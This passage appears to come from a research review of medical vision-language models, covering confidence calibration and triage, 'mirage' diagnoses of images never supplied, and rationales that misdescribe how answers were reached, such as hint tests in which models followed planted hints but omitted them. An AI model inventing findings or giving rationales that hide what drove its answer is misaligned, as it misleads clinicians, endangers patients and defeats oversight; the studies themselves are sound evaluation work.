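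### Training a model to report its confidence

The simplest repair rescales the model's confidence without changing the model. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 60% of the time, the software displays 60% instead. This corrects the calibration but doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. *Hallucination-Aware Calibration*, a project page for the work by Byun and colleagues, demonstrates this with InternVL3-8B, an open model, on written answers about radiology images. The model's AUROC, which measures how well that ranking separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.614 both before and after rescaling. Byun and colleagues' method adds a separate score for whether the image supports the answer, which improved both calibration and ranking.

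*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) introduces ConRad, a method that trains a vision-language model to state its confidence in the radiology reports it writes, so that radiologists can concentrate on the doubtful ones. The training uses a scoring rule that compares the stated confidence with the report's actual accuracy.

The Brier score is one such rule. It is proper, which means that a model whose reports are right 70% of the time gets its best average score by stating 70% confidence. Over many reports, training to improve this score moves the model's stated confidence towards its real success rate.

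A scoring rule requires judging whether each answer is correct, which is harder for a report than for an exam question. A report can be right about the heart and wrong about the lungs, so a confidence figure is most useful when it applies to a single statement. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) applied similar training to individual questions about medical images. They combined a Brier-style penalty with a term that stops the model from drifting towards extreme confidence.

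Microsoft's CARE-X model instead produces a probability score alongside its report, so it doesn't have to put its confidence into words. Small additional components calculate the score from the same internal representation of the image that the text generator uses. A hospital can then set a low cut-off for screening, where missing a disease is the main concern, and a higher one for confirming a diagnosis.

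### How many answers could go without review

A better confidence signal is useful only if it lets doctors safely check fewer answers. *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, June 2026) compared seven ways of estimating confidence, using five open models and three sets of questions about medical images. The weakest methods gave high confidence to 41% to 45% of the wrong answers. The best method was a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal state and predicts whether the answer is right. It gave high confidence to only 1% to 4% of the wrong answers.

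A probe can achieve a low figure by rarely assigning high confidence, so the best probe's result is less reassuring than it looks. *Adapt or Calibrate?*, the retitled October revision (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026), therefore measures how many answers could go without review. In its setup, a hospital would check a model's answers to a set of the hospital's own questions and use the results to choose a confidence cut-off. The cut-off is certified if a statistical upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers, valid with 95% probability, is within a chosen tolerance. A doctor would review every answer below the cut-off.

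The table gives the best results at a 20% tolerance, using one cut-off for all five models. The radiology set required 1,000 checked questions, and the other two sets required 2,500 each. For the last column, half of these questions were used to retrain a probe previously trained only on everyday photographs.

| Questions | Average accuracy of the models | Answers accepted, cut-off only | Answers accepted, retrained probe |
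|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology (SLAKE) | 61% | 11.3% | 37.6% |
| Mixed specialties (GMAI-MMBench) | 47% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| Pathology (PATH-VQA) | 40% | 0% | 11.4% |

Asking the models to rate their own answers from 0 to 100 was among the least useful methods. Its calibration error was between 30 and 47 percentage points, and it could not certify any answers in any of the three sets. But a low calibration error did not guarantee that a method would certify more answers. One probe had an error of only three points on the radiology questions and certified 7.6% of the answers, fewer than the 11.5% that a simple measure based on token probabilities certified with the same checked questions. Certification depends on how few errors there are among the most confident answers, and calibration error can hide this because it is an average over all answers.

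A hospital with a good model could do better than the table suggests, because the shared cut-off must also work for the weakest of the five models. On the radiology questions, each of the three most accurate models could have about half its answers accepted without retraining, and InternVL3.5-14B reached 70% with retraining. However, a 20% tolerance allows one accepted answer in five to be wrong. Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose that tolerance as an illustration and don't propose it for clinical use. At a 10% tolerance, no shared cut-off qualified and the best single model could have only 27% of its radiology answers accepted, while at 5% no model could have any accepted.

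A supplier's default setting has limits too. When the researchers accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 and checked none locally, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations of probe, model and question set in which any answers met that threshold. Even a certified cut-off is valid only for questions like those the hospital used to set it. If the hospital changed scanners or its mix of patients shifted, it would have to check a new batch of answers.

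A confidence score can also predict errors without reflecting what is in the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the text of the questions, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of the probes trained on everyday photographs. It had presumably learned which types of question the models tend to get right. The researchers also replaced medical images with unrelated photographs and looked for answers that stayed the same. Those answers had not depended on the patient's scan, but none of the trained probes had been less confident in them, even after retraining on medical questions.

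## Image findings reported when no image was supplied

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University asked leading vision-language models about X-rays, slides and photographs without attaching them, and the models often described them anyway. The study calls it a mirage when a model describes an image it never received without expressing doubt or admitting to an assumption.

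Asadi and colleagues distinguish a mirage from a hallucination, which they define as an unsupported detail added to a task that is otherwise real. A model that receives a chest X-ray and reports a rib fracture that isn't there is hallucinating. In a mirage, the model describes an X-ray it never received, so the whole basis of the answer is false. Under the broader definition of hallucination given earlier, a mirage is an extreme case. Its findings can still be correct by luck, because a report of clear lungs will be true of many patients.

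The researchers built Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, from medical scans to plants and licence plates, to measure how often this happens. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 checked whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and any reply that did neither counted as a mirage. The mirage rate averaged over 60%, and rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence.

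The published examples are specific, although this way of counting could also include vague replies that described nothing. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a large stroke on the left side of the brain. When asked about the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 identified kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle, both with textbook detail.

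The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The researchers had told the model that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged it to name a disease. GPT-5 made the opposite error when it reported a clear chest X-ray, which a doctor may be less likely to question.

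### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks without the images. They define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 456 of the 1,042 questions (43.8%) in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark. With images it scored 61.5%, so its mirage score was 43.8 / 61.5 = 71%. The study reports that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without images, and that for every model on every benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added.

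The study's own counts don't fully support the second claim. The table gives the ratios they imply for two medical benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MicroVQA | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% |
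| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% |

More than half of Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on both benchmarks came from the images. The counts come from a later experiment in the same study, so the difference may be due to separate runs.

The mirage score also doesn't correct for chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 75% with the images and 50% by guessing at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. A high score therefore shows that a benchmark is a weak test of image reading, but it doesn't show that the model ignores images when it has them.

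Researchers trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, after removing the images. On a held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described visual findings, and some were indistinguishable from the benchmark's reference explanations, so a convincing description of a scan is not evidence that a model used one.

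The result is a poor measure of radiologists' ability, because they had not practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The small model had, and it had learned patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the effect. On 2,548 questions, a text-only medical model scored 55%, higher than two of the five multimodal models. It did best on questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

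B-Clean is the Stanford group's method for making benchmarks fairer. It runs every model without images, removes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. In a test of three models on three benchmarks, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions, and the ranking of the models changed on two benchmarks.

Some of those questions probably needed the image. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are also unusually hard for a model that follows cues in the text, because on each of them those cues had led all three models to a wrong answer or none. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the cleaned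 scores as absolute measures.

The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the study "damning" and saw it as support for Anh Totti Nguyen's earlier papers on the visual failures of these models. The study doesn't claim that models never use images, and its results would contradict that. With images, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 73% of the cleaned questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. No model had answered any of those questions correctly without the images.

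### Why a model answers anyway

A model that has no image could be guessing from the question. To test this, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They infer that the model works in two ways and picks up on more hidden cues when it proceeds as if an image were present.

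Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image, and this test suggests that this method misses some of them. The test is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because it involved only one model and the added instruction asked for a written reason as well as changing the model's information about the image. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism.

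In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models. They labelled a reply to a real image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They then paired it with a reply to a reworded version of the question that the model had declined to answer without the image. Using the models' internal activity, their best probe told the two replies apart 96% to 97% of the time on radiology questions, but only 71% to 76% of the time on medical exam questions that supply more text. They hypothesize that some mirages come from cues in the text, while in others the model forms an internal substitute for the image. The labels are imperfect because a model may use the image and still give the same answer it gave without it.

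Training offers a more general explanation. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. Standard training penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. On average, the model that ignores images pays an extra penalty of

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H measures the uncertainty about the answer that remains, so the difference is the information the image adds once the question is known. If 90% of the fracture questions in a training set have the answer "yes", the uncertainty before seeing the image is only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Ignoring the image then costs at most 0.47 bits per question, which gives the model less reason to learn to use it.

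Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so this stage of training doesn't penalise a model for answering when the image is missing. Most benchmarks similarly don't penalise a wrong guess.

### When an upload fails

Suppose a hospital program asks a model to report on a chest X-ray, but the image fails to upload. The model receives only the text of the request, which may state that one image is attached. Conventional software would normally return an error, but a vision-language model may return a finished report that looks like any other. A radiologist who opens the scan could notice that the report doesn't match it, but a program that files the report or orders the next test has only the report's text.

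Asadi and colleagues found that public chat apps acknowledged a missing image more often than the same companies' models did through the interfaces that software developers use. Clinical software is more likely to use the developer interfaces. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt also appeared to disable the protection in the chat apps.

OpenAI had reported before the Stanford study that a strict output format can make the problem worse. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. When the prompt required a fixed format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 89% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-5.1. With looser format requirements, the rates were 54% for GPT-5.2 and 34% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 gave the format priority over abstaining. This accounts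 for only part of the increase, since GPT-5.2 also did worse under the looser requirements. Clinical software that requires an entry in a diagnosis field creates the same conflict between following the format and abstaining.

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 11,700 requests to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain MRI or skin mole. Each request stated that one image was attached when none was, and most also gave the patient's age, sex and race. Carnegie Mellon's summary, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), reports that the models declined about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%.

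Nearly all the invented diagnoses came from GPT-5.4, which produced some for every patient description. For young Black patients whose chest X-ray was missing, it diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of replies. Gemini and Claude almost always declined to give a diagnosis, though Claude had a few exceptions. In the largest, it diagnosed melanoma in 94% of replies to a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", but in none when Vohra changed the phrase to "skin lesion".

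Both diseases are more common in the groups for which the models named them, so Vohra can't tell whether the models were reflecting real disease rates or biases in their training text. Neither explanation would justify making a diagnosis when no image was supplied.

In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude wrote in its reasoning that there was no image but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. A person reading the reasoning might treat the reply as a refusal, while software reading the diagnosis field would record a suspected cancer.

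### Defences

The simplest defence is for the software to check the input before it calls the model. It can confirm that a readable image is attached, that the image isn't blank, and that the patient identifier and body part match the request. If any check fails, the software returns an error without calling the model.

Asking the model whether it received an image is much less reliable. Vohra's format included a field for this, and Claude marked an image as present in all 100 replies about the 65-year-old white man's mole. One of Vohra's suggested remedies is a rule that blocks a diagnosis when the field marks the image as absent. The rule would have blocked no invented diagnoses in his experiment, because none of the 11,700 replies gave a diagnosis while marking the image as absent.

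A model may also flag a blank image and still answer. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model flagged the blank image on 35 of 60 Italian medical exam questions but abstained on only four to six, and it abandoned those abstentions when the researchers pressed it. Pressure also didn't separate unsupported answers from supported ones. When falsely told that others agreed on a different answer, the model changed 94% of its answers with the real image and 98% without it.

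Software can also submit the same question with and without the image and compare the answers. If the model reports the same tumour both times, the scan probably didn't determine the finding. A matching "no" is harder to interpret, because it may be correct for a healthy patient. In Lotfinia and colleagues' study, Mistral Small 4 kept 86% of its correct answers when the X-rays were missing, largely because it answered "no" to almost everything. Gemma 4 declined every question about a finding when it had no image.

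Asadi and colleagues describe a cardiac system from a companion study in which a coordinating program checks each model's answer against its answers to reworded questions and to the same question without the image. They report that these checks reduced the system's mirage rate to zero without lowering its diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages. The extra requests take time and computing power.

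Changing the prompt can also make a model more likely to abstain. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a test in which researchers covered the main lesion in 200 skin images. When asked directly for a diagnosis, MedGemma-4B still gave one for 88% of the images. Asking it to describe the image first raised its abstention rate from 12% to 72%.

Ahmed and colleagues instead trained models to decline. They paired each training question with its correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind, and taught the model to answer only when given the correct image. They tested 15 versions of ten open models on subjects ranging from chest X-rays to documents. The mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the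 same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. However, the trained models sometimes declined valid images. The false refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model, so a hospital would have to measure it for the specific version it planned to use.

### The newest models

Developers now run their own tests of how models respond to missing inputs. Anthropic used 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the company's April 2026 system card.

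The leading models of late 2026 can recognise a blank image, at least when the instructions say how to respond to one. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They replaced the scan with a plain grey image in 183 cases. None of the models reported the finding, and all asked for a better image. The instructions listed this request as an option, which makes the test easier than Phantom-0. A grey image also differs from a failed upload, where the model receives no image.

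The same models did much worse when only the relevant part of the image was missing. Gurram and colleagues used software to erase the lesion from 219 images and fill the gap with matching background. The nine models still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of these images, compared with 9% to 31% of ordinary images without a lesion. To check whether the editing itself affected the answers, the researchers made a similar edit elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. The models said the lesion was absent more often when it had been erased than when the edit was elsewhere, so they were using the image to some extent.

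Two specialists reviewed 36 of the images edited to erase the finding and still saw it in 16. The commercial models reported the finding 43% of the time on the 20 images the specialists judged free of it.

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images. It reported only 10% of the erased lesions and was right on 85% of the images that contained one, about as many as the commercial models. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, it did no better than the model it was built from. Each pair came from the same patient, and only one frame showed a polyp. A later version, trained on both edited and unedited images, did better than two of three leading commercial models on frames from a hospital not represented in its training data. However, it reported 22% of the erased lesions in a new set of images, compared with 8% for the first version.

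## Rationales that did not produce the answer

A model's rationale can misdescribe how the model reached its diagnosis, even when the model has all the information it needs and the diagnosis is right. Reading the rationale more carefully won't reveal this, so researchers change one thing at a time, in the question or in the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes and whether the rationale mentions the reason.

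### Four tests on one patient

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain two days after a long flight, and her left calf is swollen. The options are (A) pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, (B) pneumonia, (C) a collapsed lung and (D) a panic attack. A model chooses A and gives three reasons. The flight raised her risk of a clot, the swollen calf suggests that one formed in her leg, and the sudden breathlessness suggests that part of it reached her lungs.

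One test is to delete the sentence about the calf from the reasoning, or change it to "the calf is normal", and have the model continue from the altered text. If the model still answers A, it may not have needed that sentence. But the question still mentions the swollen calf, so the model could have worked out the answer again from there. Some studies therefore mask the finding in the question, which tests whether the answer depended on the finding rather than on the sentence about it.

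A researcher can also change a clinically important fact in the question, such as replacing a swollen calf with a normal one, so that both calves are normal. Pulmonary embolism may still be the best answer, so a model that keeps it hasn't necessarily failed. But if the rationale still cites a swollen calf, it contradicts the facts in the question.

Reordering the options tests whether their position affects the model's answer. If pulmonary embolism and collapsed lung swap places, the answer should move from A to C. A model that stays with A and writes a persuasive case for a collapsed lung has chosen by letter, but its rationale doesn't mention this.

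Finally, the researcher can plant a hint, such as "the correct answer is B", where B is pneumonia. If the model switches to B and explains that the pain and breathlessness suggest an infection, its rationale omits the hint that caused the switch. This result is the easiest to interpret because the researcher knows what changed the answer.

### Hints in commercial models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran three of these tests on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Correct hints raised accuracy to 99% or 100%. The table shows the results for incorrect hints.

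| Model | Chose the hinted option | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The switching is not very surprising, since the hint stated outright that an option was correct and developers train these models to follow instructions. A doctor's tentative suggestion, which the study didn't test, might have less influence. Failing to mention the hint is more troubling, because a doctor who reads a well-argued case for pneumonia can't tell that the model was repeating a diagnosis suggested in the referral letter. Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the other models, but when it mentioned one, the reader at least had a reason to discount the answer.

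Some models may acknowledge a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the text that users see. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models on general rather than medical questions. The models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning they wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. These rates come from keyword matches, which can count a passing mention as an acknowledgement. Even so, a medical product that shows only the final explanation could hide the only mention of the hint.

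Afolabi and colleagues found that the position of the options had little effect on models' answers. They showed each model three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, then asked a question with a different correct option. The models chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. In a 2023 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, a similar pattern cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36%, and the models' rationales never mentioned the pattern.

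In the deletion test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the part of the question that supported each one. The researchers blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

That figure is less damning than it sounds, because a competent doctor would probably still suspect a clot in the woman with the swollen calf if any one clue were missing. A clue can contribute to a diagnosis without being necessary. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

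They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But the two groups differed greatly in size. GPT-5 got only eight questions wrong, and correcting a third of those would affect fewer answers than spoiling 5% of the other 92. In all three models, the deletions spoiled more answers than they corrected, lowering overall accuracy by one to five points.

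### Reasoning that misses a changed fact

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions, using 30 kinds of edit to the questions or the reasoning. The main result is that when an edit negated a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), reversed the severity of a condition, or changed the patient's age or sex, in 72.9% of cases the reasoning did not reflect the change and the answer stayed the same. This figure covers only the 11 open models, because the researchers had not stored the reasoning of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

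| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose acetazolamide as the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's reasoning was still about the acute form and it chose the same drug, although chronic mountain sickness is a different disease.

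The 72.9% is not an error rate, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. A good rationale might also leave out a new fact that made no difference, such as the patient's sex in a question about a drug's side effects. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their main measure can't detect a model that considered the new fact and dismissed it without comment. They also used a language model to score the reasoning on its meaning rather than its exact words, and got almost the same result, 74.3%. This rules out paraphrase as the explanation, but the models may still have considered and dismissed the new fact without saying so.

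In 16.6% of cases, the answer changed after the edit but the reasoning did not mention the changed fact. This is more direct evidence of a misreport than the 72.9% figure. The share was 36% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 53% for Meditron-7B, a medical model. Both models look better than the rest on the 72.9% measure alone, because their answers changed more often.

The clinicians reviewed 75 of the changed answers and agreed that ten were clinically harmful. In one, the model reclassified a patient with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as non-urgent after the researchers changed the patient's age or sex.

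Xu and colleagues also altered the models' reasoning. They cut it short, deleted steps, swapped key words, inserted filler or changed the order, then had the model continue to an answer. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Because the models still had the question, this result shows that they could answer without intact reasoning, but not that they ignored intact reasoning.

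The study calls such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, which would mean that it misdescribes what did drive the answer. Decorative reasoning can still contain correct and useful medical information.

### Why correct answers can score worse

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again. On average, 23.3% of the concepts changed the answer when removed. The share was 21.2% when the model's original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong.

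One case concerns a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart, whose mother had taken lithium early in pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and correctly expected low levels of a hormone that controls calcium. Removing the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but removing the facial features did not. The study counted three of the model's five concepts as causes of the answer, a score of 60%. But two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and the hormone deficiency, were the model's conclusions rather than findings in the case, so it is unclear what removing them from the question tested.

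Bolla and colleagues call the lower score for correct answers a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and rationalise them afterwards. Question difficulty could also explain the lower score. Easy questions tend to contain several clues pointing to the same diagnosis, so a model usually gets them right and keeps its answer when one clue is missing. On a hard question, a single finding may decide the answer. The scores did rise with difficulty, although only 23 questions counted as hard.

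Random variation could add to the gap. If a model gives one answer nine times in ten and another the rest of the time, two runs of an unchanged question will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A deletion that had no effect could therefore appear to change the answer. Bolla and colleagues found higher scores where a model's answers were less consistent, as expected if random variation contributed. Their result is a good reason not to treat a correct answer as proof of a faithful rationale, but it is weaker evidence that correct answers have worse rationales than wrong ones.

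The study also casts doubt on using a second model to confirm the first. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Part of this low overlap is run-to-run variation, since the concepts a single model cited overlapped by only 3% to 13% from one run to the next. Two models that both diagnose pneumonia may have reached that answer for different reasons, or both may have followed the same misleading hint.

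Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviewed the ways of scoring clinical reasoning and found faithfulness the weakest area. It identified one clinical study that tested faithfulness by removing evidence, though its search was not exhaustive. Faithfulness may be harder to test in a long patient record, where the same finding can appear in a dozen notes, so deleting one mention changes little.

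### Using the reasoning or deferring to it

A model that changes its answer to match altered reasoning might be using the reasoning, or it might be following whatever text someone gives it. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. They used 1,000 questions about radiology images for each model. Their main results come from the roughly half of those questions that had closed answers, mostly yes or no.

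Suppose the woman's scan shows a clot in her right lung. The model answers "yes" when asked whether there is a clot on the right, and its reasoning mentions the right lung. The researchers change "right" to "left" in the reasoning but do not change the scan. If the reasoning determines the answer, the answer should become "no".

Each model received the edited text in several ways. In some versions, the text appeared in the prompt with a label, such as a senior radiologist's note. In another, it took the place of the model's own reasoning, and the model continued from it. The table shows how often the answer changed to match the edit.

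| How the model received the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| As its own preceding text | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As "evidence", with an instruction to trust it | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| As "evidence", with no instruction | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 24.2% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 24.0% | 42.5% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 16.0% | 45.9% |

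Deference explains part of MedGemma's behaviour. It followed the edit nine percentage points less often when it was not instructed to trust the text, and it followed a student slightly less often than a senior radiologist. LLaVA-Med showed neither effect. Both models followed the edit most often when it replaced their own reasoning, with no instruction or outside authority to defer to. Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content of the edit.

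These results seem to contradict those of Xu and colleagues, whose models were barely affected by damage to their reasoning. The difference probably lies in what the researchers changed. The reasoning in this study averaged only 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma, and it often contained the answer. For example, "The cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged" already answers the question of whether the heart is enlarged. Reversing such a sentence gives the model the opposite answer, whereas a model can still work out the answer when a step is deleted from a longer argument.

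A faithful rationale, one that determines the answer, can also carry an early mistake into the diagnosis. The scan had not changed, so a model that followed the edited text was relying on it over the image. When the researchers presented that text as evidence to trust, it overturned 86 of LLaVA-Med's 265 correct yes-or-no answers and 172 of MedGemma's 374.

The models were worst at following edits that swapped left and right. Even when the edit was presented as the model's own text, LLaVA-Med's answer matched it only 17% of the time and MedGemma's 47%, compared with 86% and 74% for edits that changed whether a finding was present. These left-right results come from fewer than 40 questions per model, but treating the wrong side is a serious error, and the weakness would not be visible in an overall faithfulness score.

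### How step-by-step reasoning can still help

Writing out reasoning can make a model more accurate. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks and found that adding "Let's think step by step" to each question significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%.

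Other studies have found less benefit from explicit reasoning. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) compared 15 models on difficult medical prompts. Those with explicit reasoning hallucinated in 68.7% of responses, compared with 64.7% for the others. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because the models also differed in many other ways. Xu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing the same nine open models with and without step-by-step reasoning. The median difference in accuracy was close to zero, and Llama-3.1-8B did 12 points worse with reasoning. All nine were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the benefit may depend on the model and the task.

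A reduction in hallucinations is consistent with the evidence of unfaithful rationales, because a hallucination test compares the output with medical facts, not with the process that produced the answer. Suppose a model chooses pneumonia for the woman with the swollen calf when it has to answer immediately, but pulmonary embolism after writing out its reasoning. Writing the text improved the answer, but the three reasons in the text may not be what changed it.

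Alternatively, a longer output may help because it gives the model more computation before it answers. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed. In other work, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. The 2025 hallucination study attributes its improvement to models checking their own work, but judging by the improvement alone, extra computation could also be the cause.

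A model can also misdescribe its method when its answer is right. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined a memorized approximation with some exact arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one. Tests that only change a model's input would not necessarily expose such a shortcut, since the stated method gives the same result.

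Barez and colleagues accept, however, that a model may need to write down intermediate steps to solve a complex problem, and those steps are then part of the computation. They suggest assessing faithfulness for each type of task. A rationale for a complicated treatment plan may reveal more about how the model reached its answer than a rationale for a diagnosis it can make without intermediate steps.

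*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes the hint test. It ran the test on three small models with general questions, and the test labelled at least 80% of rationales unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint that had changed the answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to some of the answers, even though it omitted the hint.

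In the same study, the researchers asked models for many rationales instead of one. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 rationales about 90% of the time. This supports the researchers' argument that a rationale that omits the hint may just be incomplete. Asking for more rationales made little difference when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting.

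This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but it gives little reassurance to a doctor, who normally reads only one rationale. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%. A model could therefore do well on the repeated test while leaving the hint out of 87% of its rationales.

### What a doctor can check

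The statements in a rationale can be true even if they played no part in producing the answer. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justify it with textbook knowledge. On this view, the justification would be unfaithful, but a doctor could still use it to check the diagnosis. They warn that such a justification could also encourage too much trust and hide a systematic error.

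For the woman with chest pain, a doctor can confirm the flight, examine the calf and decide whether the findings justify a scan. Comparing the rationale with the chart would also catch mistakes like the one Llama made about mountain sickness, where the reasoning described a different condition from the one in the question.

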